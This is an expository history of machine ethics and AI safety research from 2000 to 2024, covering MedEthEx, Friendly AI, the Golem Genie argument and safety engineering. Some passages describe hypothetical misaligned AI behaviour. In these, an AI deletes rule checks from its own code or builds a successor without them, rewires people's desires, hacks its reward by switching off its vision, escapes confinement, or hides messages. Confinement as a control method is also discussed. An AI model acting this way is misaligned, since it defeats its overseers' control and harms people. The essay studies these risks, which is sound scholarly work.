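# How the machine ethics and AI safety literatures diverged and reconverged, 2000 to 2024

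## Two research programmes for making machines behave well, 2000 to 2009

Machine ethics is research on building machines that can take moral considerations into account when they act. It became a small academic field after 2000, as philosophers and computer scientists asked whether a program could apply a moral theory or learn moral judgment from examples. AI safety, which is research on preventing accidents and catastrophes from AI systems, barely existed as a field in those years. A handful of writers, many of them outside philosophy and AI departments, asked what goals to give a different kind of machine, a future one far more capable than people.

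AI ethics, despite its name, is a separate literature from machine ethics. It deals with the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems in use. Its questions include whether a program that screens loan applications treats applicants fairly, and who is responsible for the program's mistakes. Machine ethicists ask instead what the program itself should be able to work out about right and wrong. They made a similar distinction early on. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* describes machine morality, another name for the field, as a search for ways to put moral decision-making into computers and robots, and distinguishes it from the debate about whether new technologies are desirable at all.

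### Can a computer run a moral theory?

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser gave machine ethics much of its agenda in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). Allen was not an ethicist. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), he described himself as a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and taken many graduate courses in computer science. He took his idea to Varner, an ethicist, and began with the technical question of whether anyone could compute what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires.

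A robot that can do useful things without supervision can also do harm without it. Its designers may therefore need to make it an artificial moral agent, a machine built to make or act on moral judgments. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw two obstacles to this. First, ethicists disagree about which moral theory is right, and even about what makes an agent moral, since a utilitarian looks at the results of an act and a Kantian at the reasons for it. Second, even an agreed theory might require more computation than any machine could supply.

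The top-down approach programs a stated moral theory or set of rules into a machine. Utilitarianism seems the natural candidate because it resembles an algorithm. A machine would list the available acts, add up the good and bad that each would bring to everyone affected, and choose the act with the highest total. But effects have further effects, and the theory sets no point at which to stop counting. Kant's theory permits an act only if the agent could will that everyone follow the same maxim, or personal rule of action. To apply this test, a machine would have to identify the maxim behind a proposed act and work out what a world of people following it would be like, which requires a great deal of knowledge about people.

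Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, thought the Kantian route more promising than this suggests. On one formal reading of Kant, a machine could sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency, with the help of a stock of subsidiary maxims. But if a new maxim contradicts the stock, at least one maxim has to be dropped, and being older is a poor reason for keeping a maxim. Powers accepted that the builder would need rules of priority, which Kant does not provide.

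The bottom-up approach has a machine learn moral judgment from cases or experience. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered training a machine through approval and disapproval, roughly as parents train a child, and letting cooperative behaviour evolve among simulated agents that play simple games against one another. Neither method requires anyone to decide beforehand which moral theory is correct. However, the machine may pick up its trainers' mistakes along with their insights, and a strategy that does well in a simple game may be of little use in a hospital. Wallach (2007), an ethicist who became Allen's main collaborator, also counted an engineer's ordinary fine-tuning as a bottom-up method, and conceded that complex agents of any kind are difficult to evolve in a computer.

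(Allen later recalled that the label "top-down" came in with the book he wrote with Wallach. It is a little older than that: their 2005 conference paper already has both labels in its title.)

To test whether a machine built to behave well actually does so, Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted Alan Turing's 1950 test for intelligence, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. In the moral Turing test, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which one it is. One flaw is that a machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than the person.

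Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative version of the test. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant behaviour, one of a person's conduct and one of a machine's, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the judge does not choose it significantly more often than the person. Because the judge compares conduct, the machine need not be able to explain itself. But ordinary human conduct is a low bar, and people may reasonably demand more of a machine, even though moral perfection might be impossible to compute.

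Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, suggested instead comparing the machine with a trained ethicist and showing the reasoning of both. This sets a higher standard, but it also brings back the problem the test was supposed to avoid, because someone has to choose the ethicist.

### The 2005 symposium

The Andersons did more than anyone to turn these questions into a field. In autumn 2005, they and the computer scientist Chris Armen chaired a symposium on machine ethics held by AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers (AAAI 2005, programme). The proceedings contain nineteen papers and a preface (AAAI 2005, contents list).

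Researchers proposed widely different methods. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello wanted to write ethical codes in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so that a computer could prove that a robot takes only permissible actions. They left open which code to use. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki instead proposed mining the web for common opinion about how people behave, arguing that imitating millions of people might be safer than imitating a few ethicists. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. It gave plausible answers on cases outside its training set, but Guarini concluded that learning from cases was not enough, because an agent needs principles to revise what it has learned.

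Others doubted some or all of the project. Steve Torrance argued that a full ethical agent must be organic, because only organic beings are genuinely sentient. Susan Anderson rejected the best-known proposal, Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, as a basis for machine ethics. The laws require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. She objected largely because they allow people to mistreat robots that may have moral standing, or that resemble beings who do.

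Judging by their titles, none of the papers addressed superintelligence. The closest was *Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us*, Bringsjord's reply to a pessimistic magazine article by the computer scientist Bill Joy.

### A worked example: MedEthEx

The Andersons wanted to build what the philosopher James Moor called an explicit ethical agent, which represents ethical principles and calculates from them, so it can cite a principle to justify its actions. Moor contrasted this with an implicit ethical agent, which behaves acceptably because its programmer made sure it would.

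*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their first attempt, a purely top-down utilitarian program called Jeremy, after Bentham. For each person an action would affect, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. For example, a mild pleasure that is very likely contributes 0.8. The program worked, but its makers rejected utilitarianism because it would allow killing one person to save five.

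They moved to a theory with several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. The philosopher W. D. Ross had proposed such a theory in 1930, but he offered little beyond an appeal to intuition for cases where duties conflict. MedEthEx, their medical advice program, was an attempt to learn a procedure for resolving these conflicts from cases. It handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

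MedEthEx scores each option on three duties. Nonmaleficence, the duty to avoid harm, and beneficence, the duty to improve the patient's life, each run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Respect for autonomy takes only three values here: −1 for trying again to change the patient's mind, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints like pain or irrational fear.

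The program learned from four cases. The scores below follow the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| medicine that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
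| chemotherapy that would add a few months, convinced that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

For each case the program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. The antibiotic case becomes −4, −4, +3: accepting does far worse on harm and benefit and better on autonomy. Swapping the options yields four examples of what not to prefer. A technique called inductive logic programming then searches for a rule that covers every correct preference and none of the incorrect ones. It starts from the absurdly general hypothesis that every action beats every other, and tightens it. MedEthEx ended up preferring one action to another if any of these conditions holds:

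- it leads by at least 3 on autonomy;
- it trails by no more than 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy;
- it leads by at least 1 on nonmaleficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy;
- it leads by at least 3 on beneficence and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.

The rule is to challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence.

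In one case outside the training set, a patient refuses a life-saving drug because of a false rumour. Trying again scores +2 on avoiding harm, +2 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +1. Trying again therefore leads by 4 on both harm and benefit and trails by 2 on autonomy. This satisfies the condition on nonmaleficence, so the verdict is to try again. The religious patient's case differs by only one point, with trying again trailing by 3 on autonomy. No condition then supports trying again, and the verdict is to accept a refusal that will probably kill him. The outcome depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and MedEthEx calculates the autonomy score from the user's answers to its questions rather than judging this itself.

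The dilemma has only eighteen cases, one for each combination of three levels of harm, three of benefit and two kinds of refusal, so an eighteen-row lookup table would have given the same advice. Anderson and colleagues stress that training on four cases produced the right answer in all fourteen of the others. But half of the eighteen involve a fully autonomous refusal, and the condition on autonomy alone decides all nine of those. The "right" answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, so agreement with them is a modest test.

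The table would lack a reason. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before, and they took this as evidence that machine learning could help advance ethical theory. They also used the principle in EthEl, a prototype for elder care that reminds a patient to take medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to notify a supervisor.

### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

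Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit organisation, in 2000. The institute published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI* the following year. Its subject is a hypothetical AI that can rewrite its own code. Each improvement would make it better at making improvements, so it might pass human ability and keep going. Yudkowsky called such a system Friendly AI if its goals were good for humanity and stayed that way as it rewrote itself.

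Yudkowsky also rejected Asimov's laws, though for a very different reason from Susan Anderson's. He thought that people who reach for such laws imagine a human-like mind with selfish urges and then add rules to restrain it. He called this the adversarial attitude. He saw no reason to expect an AI to have those urges unless somebody put them there. He also thought that a designer who has to restrain a much cleverer mind has already failed. The aim, in his view, should be a machine that does not want to get round the rules, because its own goals are the right ones.

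Yudkowsky argued that good goals would survive self-modification because an AI judges any proposed change to itself by the goals it has now. If its highest goal is to benefit people, it will predict that people would benefit less if it dropped that goal, and it will reject the change. By the same reasoning, a machine with slightly wrong goals would protect those just as firmly. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat its stated goals as an approximation of what its programmers were trying to describe. It would then take their corrections as information about what they meant, and would have no reason to resist them.

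Yudkowsky proposed a target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act where those wishes agree. In one of his illustrations, a man asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without getting him the diamond. If he knew what the AI knows, he would ask for box B.

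Yudkowsky extends this from what one person would want with more facts to what everybody would want with more facts and more reflection. He tries to identify how the extrapolation can go wrong. A person's extrapolated wishes may scatter over many possible outcomes, contradict each other, or lie so far from their present views that they would no longer recognise them. He proposes that the AI should act only on wishes that are fairly clear and widely shared, and that it should need less agreement to hold back than to go ahead.

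Programming a machine with the best available morality has two problems. First, moral views improve, and a machine that preserved the ethics of ancient Greece would have preserved its slavery. Second, people would fight over whose morality to use, whereas a procedure that takes everyone into account gives them less to fight about.

None of this was close to an implementation. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes what the AI should aim at but barely addresses how a computer could extrapolate anyone's wishes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the text was provisional, joking that it was written in May and should hold good until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight.

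### A rejected paper

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did submit a paper on superintelligence to the 2005 symposium, and the paper fits neither programme neatly. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) describes a mind as a set of interacting reinforcement learning processes, each of which learns whatever behaviour earns it reward. Evolution fixed the rewards that drive people, but designers can choose those that drive machines. Hibbard would choose the long-term life satisfaction of all humans, as they themselves express it, with priority for the least happy.

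Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximises happiness might kill people who are inconsolably unhappy, so he suggested giving the dead the lowest possible score. Critics in online discussions had also warned that the machine might manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard called this absurd, since a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than people do. This doesn't answer the objection, because a machine that can tell a doll from a person may still make dolls if its reward counts them. The paper's central thesis is political. Hibbard wanted a public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, and international treaties to extend the regulation worldwide.

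The organisers turned the paper down and invited Hibbard to present a poster and a short abstract instead. He blamed poor reviewing, and in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* he criticised the symposium itself. He wrote that every paper about implementation except Guarini's relied on logic, and that reinforcement learning, which he considered the essence of intelligence, was missing. He argued that an intelligent machine builds its own model of the world from experience, and that this model is liable to override any ethics its designers wrote in logic. He also complained that the symposium had no serious discussion of mass unemployment and had rejected at least one other paper on such questions, by a well-known writer he did not name.

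This is an aggrieved author's account, and the organisers may have remembered things differently. He overstates part of it, since Rzepka and Araki's proposal relied on statistics from the web and the Andersons used machine learning to produce their logical rules. He has a better case on reinforcement learning, at least judging by the titles, since none of the nineteen mentions it.

### The two programmes compared

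In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen summarised machine ethics in terms of the top-down and bottom-up approaches. They found neither sufficient alone and recommended combining them. They also ranked machines by how much moral assessment the machines do themselves. At the lowest level, operational morality, a machine has only the values its designers deliberately gave it. At the next, functional morality, it can assess some morally significant features of a situation itself. Wallach and Allen considered full moral agency a distant prospect, and did not think engineers needed to wait for it.

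Machine ethicists had in mind extensions of machines already on sale or in the laboratory, such as care robots, driverless cars and armed military vehicles. A typical question was whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays its owner's errands. Yudkowsky was concerned with a machine that could redesign itself and outthink its makers. From about 2009, safety writers argued that the methods of machine ethics fail for that kind of machine.

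The two groups' time horizons differed accordingly. Machine ethicists thought their work was already needed, or would be within a few years. Several of them doubted that the machine that worried safety writers would ever be built. Hibbard described Bringsjord as very sceptical that intelligent machines were possible. In the National Humanities Center's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen was sceptical about the Singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that safety writers feared. He knew of "friendly A.I.", which he mentioned in the same piece. On the safety side, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) covered the near future and the safety of AI that approaches human intelligence in separate sections.

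The Andersons had working code for a problem with eighteen cases, while Yudkowsky had no code for a problem that covered the whole future of humanity. Yet both programmes relied on agreement and had little to offer where disagreement persists. MedEthEx can learn a principle only from cases on which ethicists already agree, and under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would act only where people's improved wishes coincide.

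They also published in different places. Machine ethicists wrote for refereed journals, AAAI proceedings, a 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and, with *Moral Machines*, Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky published his two main texts through his own institute, where they needed no journal review and few academics had reason to look for them. The two groups had some links, though. Hibbard cited a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in a conference series on decision-making in humans and machines. Allen had published in the same series a year earlier, and one of its editors, Iva Smit, co-wrote the paper that he and Wallach gave at the 2005 symposium.

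## The argument that machine ethics would fail for superintelligent AI, 2009 to 2014

*Machine ethics and superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), an early statement of the difficulty, pointed out that machine ethicists were assuming a machine more autonomous than existing ones but less capable than a person. They also assumed that engineers would develop it in small steps and that it would operate in a society of human agents. Each assumption makes it easier to build an ethical machine. For example, if people are more capable than the machine, they can notice its mistakes and correct them in the next version.

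Shulman and his co-authors accepted that these assumptions suited the robots of the near future, but said the assumptions might not hold for a machine with human ability or more. Because such a machine could have very large effects, they thought it worth studying in advance. They presented these points as further challenges for machine ethics, not as a reason to abandon it.

A companion paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), examines theories that judge acts by their results. These theories leave many details open, and people's intuitions conflict about how to fill them in. The paper also compares a human-level machine that follows such a theory with people who profess it. Those people also have affections, habits and some sense of when to stop, while a machine might have only the theory. Shulman and his co-authors concluded that machine ethics would have to draw on moral psychology to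 succeed fully.

### The Golem Genie

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who both worked at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013), made the case at much greater length in a book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They had announced the argument in an abstract, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2011).

Muehlhauser and Helm begin with the word "intelligence". People associate it with good qualities like honesty and carefulness, so they tend to expect a superintelligent machine to be good as well. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might turn out more moral than people, partly because criminality is correlated with low IQ. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that this correlation is a fact about human minds and societies. AI researchers use "machine intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve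 goals in many different environments. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore prefer the word "superoptimizer" for a machine that is extremely good at achieving whatever goals it has. If its goal is to make paperclips, its ability will not lead it to decide that it has made enough.

Muehlhauser and Helm then ask the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie, who announces that it will return in fifty years. The reader must then give it a consistent set of moral principles that covers every possible situation, and the genie will enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time. If the reader has nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told, with results nobody wanted.

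The genie is dangerous because of its superpower and its literalness. It can reshape the world by methods so efficient that people would not expect them, and it recognises only precise specifications, so it misses what a person would regard as common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a superoptimizer would have both properties. It could rearrange any matter within its reach, and it need not have common sense, which they consider a set of psychological adaptations peculiar to humans.

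Philosophers already criticise moral theories by looking for cases where the theories require something repugnant. A strict duty to keep promises, for example, might forbid someone on the way to a lunch appointment from stopping to save a car crash victim. This does little harm in ordinary life because people drop a theory when its demands become absurd, but the genie would keep following it.

### Moral theories under the test

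Muehlhauser and Helm first consider hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure matters. According to research they cite, pleasure is a gloss that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine that aimed to maximise this gloss could alter everyone's brain so that lying still on the ground felt as good as anything can. If its definition of pleasure also covered reward signals in digital minds, it could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny programs, each with its reward signal as high as possible.

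Negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering, does even worse. If the machine painlessly killed everybody, there would be no human suffering left.

A machine that satisfied people's desires could be dangerous, even though it would leave them to decide what they want. One person's desires may contradict each other, and satisfying one person may mean frustrating another. It might also be easier for the machine to change people's desires than to build a world that meets them. For example, it would fully achieve its goal if it rewired everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

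Rules may also conflict or fail to cover a situation, and a rule against harming people gives no guidance when every option harms somebody. Muehlhauser and Helm consider two ways to add a rule. If programmers add it outside the machine's goals, as a check on its actions, the rule is an obstacle to those goals, and the machine could delete it from its own code or build a second machine without it. Yudkowsky had already made a similar objection to Asimov's laws. If programmers instead make the rule one of the machine's goals, the machine has no reason to evade it, but the programmers must define "harm" and "human" precisely. Defining harm as pain in the nervous system raises the same problem as pleasure.

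The bottom-up approach avoids definitions by having machines learn moral principles from cases. Guarini's neural network and Rzepka and Araki's proposal to mine the web, both from the 2005 symposium, are among the systems of this kind that Muehlhauser and Helm mention. They see two dangers in the approach. The training cases and the cases held back for testing may share a coincidental pattern, so a machine could learn that pattern instead of the moral principle and still pass the test. A superoptimizer would also create situations unlike any in its training.

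Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the academic John Danaher reconstructs the argument and makes clear that the top-down and bottom-up approaches fail in different ways. A machine built top-down might follow the best available moral theory and still be a disaster, while programmers using the bottom-up approach may be unable to get the right values into the machine at all.

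### The tank story

Muehlhauser and Helm quote a story about the US army to illustrate the danger of coincidental patterns. Researchers trained a neural network to distinguish photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs of the forest without them. The network did well, even on photographs they had kept out of its training, but it failed on new photographs they took in the same forest. Eventually someone noticed that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

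This probably never happened. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), which introduces the story as a "legend". But the wording Muehlhauser and Helm quote matches a book that Hubert Dreyfus published the same year. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Dreyfus left out the word "legend" in that book.

An online essay, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects retellings of the tank story from several decades. They differ on almost every detail, including whose tanks they were and whether the network had picked up on the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. The most likely origin is a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin at a meeting in the early 1960s. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, Fredkin recalled telling a speaker that his network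 had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. There is no evidence that Fredkin was right about the network. Yudkowsky had told the story himself in 2008 but warned readers that it might not be true.

The danger is real, though usually less dramatic. The essay cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs was 57% accurate on that collection and 36% accurate on another. The drop is large, but the program had still learned something about cars.

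Muehlhauser and Helm draw a more doubtful lesson. They conclude that a machine can be safe only if its designers make its goals explicit, and they cite the 2005 paper by Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello on deontic logic in support. Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew nearly the opposite lesson. They believed that researchers had spent decades failing to capture common sense in rules, and that a network would generalise as people do only if it was structured like a human brain and learned from similar experience. If they were right, explicit goals would not solve the problem either.

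### From psychology to ideal preferences

Muehlhauser and Helm wanted stronger evidence than intuitions about imaginary genies. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Very few of the men noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made, for example by praising the woman's smile when they had picked a solemn face.

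They also cite studies in which smells or a feeling of cleanliness affected moral judgments, although one, judging by its title, measured task performance and helping instead. Neuroscientists had found that the brain assigns value through several processes at once, some habitual and some deliberate. Muehlhauser and Helm infer that human values are complex and that people don't know their own values well.

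This is in tension with the first half of their argument, which relies on the reader's moral intuitions. The reader is meant to recoil from a world of blissful people lying on the ground and conclude that pleasure is not all that matters. If moral reactions depend on the smell of fresh bread, that conclusion is less secure. Danaher, too, was unsure whether the psychology strengthened the case. The psychology does support the narrower point that programmers cannot get a complete list of human values by asking people for one.

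Muehlhauser and Helm recommend ideal preference theories, which base value on what people would want under better conditions, such as having all the relevant facts. Coherent extrapolated volition is one such theory. The starting point is that people have desires about their own desires. For example, someone may want cake and wish that she didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm think these theories leave room for moral progress, and that idealised values might be simpler and more consistent than present ones.

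They also suggest a place to start. Economists had tried to infer people's utility functions, meaning consistent numerical rankings of outcomes, from their choices, but struggled because those choices are inconsistent. Muehlhauser and Helm speculate that the brain's deliberate system is more consistent than its habits, and that researchers might extract a utility function directly from that system.

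### Gaps in the argument

Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they cannot show every moral theory would fail. They list thirteen theories that they have no space to examine and invite readers to test these themselves. One of the thirteen is Ross's theory of several duties, for which they cite the Andersons' paper on MedEthEx. They therefore leave untested one of the few moral theories that machine ethicists had programmed.

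The omission matters because the utilitarian examples all involve a machine that maximises one thing. A machine with several duties might not rewire people against their will, since that would violate its duty to respect their autonomy. But this defence is probably weak. In MedEthEx, the user judges the patient's autonomy, whereas a superoptimizer would have to make that judgement itself, using a definition it might satisfy in ways nobody intended. The objection to learning from cases also applies to MedEthEx.

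A more basic question is why such a clever machine would take instructions so literally. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), described the puzzle as a fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". A machine that can outwit people must be good at predicting them, so it would surely know that people who asked for happiness did not want to lie on the ground for ever.

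Muehlhauser and Helm invite this objection by defining literalness as a failure to recognise anything imprecise. But their argument doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anyone. The machine could know exactly what its designers meant and still pursue what they wrote, because what they wrote is its goal. The designers would then have to make it care about what they meant. Yudkowsky had proposed a similar approach in 2001, in which an AI would treat its stated goals as an approximation.

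The argument also covers only some kinds of machine. Danaher notes that it treats a machine's goals as separable from its ability to act, and that some people thought a superintelligence could be kept from acting on the world at all. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves excluded AI modelled on the human brain. They also excluded the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which they thought might be unable to become superintelligent.

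They never apply the superoptimizer test to their own proposal. They leave open whose values to extrapolate, by what method, how far different people's values would converge, and whether a machine could extrapolate them without doing unacceptable harm. In one of their examples, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and their desires may converge once both learn that neither exists. This outcome depends on what the machine treats as true about God, and few believers would accept that outcome as what they really wanted.

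### Safety engineering

Muehlhauser and Helm called their own goal "a machine ethics" suitable for an intelligence explosion, and quoted with approval Moor's remark that more powerful machines need a more powerful machine ethics. But Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, rejected machine ethics as a project. He subtitled his 2013 paper *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". In the abstract, he describes attempts to let machines make ethical decisions or have rights as misguided. He calls instead for systems that can prove they are safe even as they improve themselves.

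The expanded version, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014), is milder. It objects to treating *all* intelligent machines as moral agents and proposes supplementing philosophy with engineering. Yampolskiy and Fox still complain that most papers in the field merely argue about which school of human ethics to build in. They also criticize the moral Turing test, because a machine could pass by predicting how people answer moral questions, without having any motive to act on the answers. They want a machine that is stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than one that deliberates about right and wrong and reaches uncertain conclusions.

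One method Yampolskiy and Fox discuss is confining an AI and asking it only safe questions. For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, could ask the AI which to try first. If the answer is wrong, the scientist loses three years. Because a person devised both cures, neither can be a trick by the AI to escape, and an answer of one bit per cure leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy and Fox regard confinement as a stopgap, since a superintelligence might talk its way out.

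They mainly challenge researchers to design a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would prove that the next is safe. They admit that nobody could do this. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. It may prevent a machine from proving that a successor that reasons the same way is safe. In the meantime, they want review boards for AI research, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban on projects that might lead to general AI.

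Safety engineering still involves moral questions. Yampolskiy and Fox want the AI's goals to take account of all human values at once. They also write that no machine should make important moral judgments about people unless its designers are confident, ideally with mathematical certainty, that people would truly consider those judgments ethical. An engineer would therefore need a precise account of human values, which Muehlhauser and Helm could not find. The boundary of the field was also unclear, since Yampolskiy and Fox list Friendly AI and machine ethics among several names for similar work.

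### Replies from machine ethicists and their colleagues

In a chapter for a 2012 MIT Press collection on robot ethics, Allen and Wallach answered an earlier complaint that *Moral Machines* had not given Friendly AI the consideration it deserved. They described machine ethicists and "singularitarians" as separate communities that had formed around different expectations of how capable machines would become. They agreed that a method for keeping an AI's goals stable would be valuable for artificial moral agents too, but doubted that anyone could yet say whether such a method was possible or what other advances it would require. They also saw more projects that could bring the communities together, and encouraged collaboration.

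The disagreement was about what to work on. Allen and Wallach did not argue that their methods would be safe in a superoptimizer, and Muehlhauser and Helm gave no reason not to use those methods in a care robot.

Allen went further in a 2011 online discussion at the National Humanities Center. He thought that believers in the Singularity assumed a lot, including that intelligence is fundamentally computation. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who denies that morality consists of general principles, objected to Allen's talk of machines that follow them. Allen replied that moral theories may mainly serve to evaluate actions afterwards, and that no higher principle settles every conflict between moral rules of thumb. If so, the Golem Genie is asking for a consistent set of principles for every situation when no such set exists. This would do little to reassure safety writers, because a superoptimizer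 would still have some goal.

Allen also had reservations about machine ethics. He found the Andersons' approach interesting, but had doubts about their notion of ethical expertise and their thin descriptions of the dilemmas. Still, he said he would need a much more detailed account of the risks before he agreed that nobody should attempt even limited moral machines.

Blake, Stahl and Fairweather criticize Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in *Robot Ethics: Why "Friendly AI" Won't Work*. They argue that an AI able to change its own programming might pursue some of its goals by changing others. If designers insert sympathy for humanity into a mind with an alien nature, they argue, that sympathy is likely to be among the first goals the AI discards. They recommend building social beings with a nature like ours and treating them as equals, so that an ethics like ours would follow from their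 nature.

Yudkowsky would reply that an AI judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has. Yampolskiy and Fox quote an example from his paper with Bostrom, in which Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. This argument works for a machine with one overriding goal but is less convincing for one with several conflicting goals, which might give up one to achieve the others.

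Blake and colleagues admit that a human-like nature would not guarantee good behaviour. Yampolskiy and Fox thought such a nature might be enough to make machines of roughly human ability behave well, since these would still depend on people and have to fear punishment, but they did not think it would be enough for a machine more powerful than the state.

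## How learned values and language models brought ethics into alignment research, 2014 to 2024

By 2014, safety writers had argued that a very capable machine would need an exact statement of human values, which nobody could supply. Over the next few years, many researchers instead tried having the machine infer its goal from what people do or how they react to its actions. This approach became a large part of AI alignment, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals or values people intend. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers began publishing on the subject in earnest around 2015.

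### Learning the goal

Reinforcement learning, whose absence Hibbard had noted at the 2005 symposium, was now central to alignment research. Normally a designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine learns by trial and error to earn a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes someone's actions and infers the reward function that would make them sensible.

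The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors suggested having AI systems learn values as a route to "value alignment". In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) explain that this approach appealed because written rules seemed too rigid to carry over between settings, and a fixed utility function could not reproduce anything as adaptable as a body of law.

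Reinforcement learning from human feedback became the usual method for language models. Ji, Qiu and colleagues describe it in their survey *AI Alignment* (2023). People compare answers from the model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with it. The method needs no definition of a good answer, but it depends on raters recognising one. Ji and colleagues point out that raters bring their own biases, and that some tasks are too hard for them to judge.

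In machine ethics terms, both methods are bottom-up. Yet Arnold and colleagues saw the rise of machine learning as part of a shift away from machine ethics. In their account, researchers had stopped trying to build ethics into a system's decisions and were trying to prevent the system from acting against human interests.

### From the genie to a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated the worries about superintelligence as problems for ordinary machine learning. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion, so they wrote about accidents, in which a system built for some task produces harmful results that its designer did not intend. Their main example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. It illustrates five problems:

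- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the owners about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
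- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office, and the same methods are dangerous in a factory.

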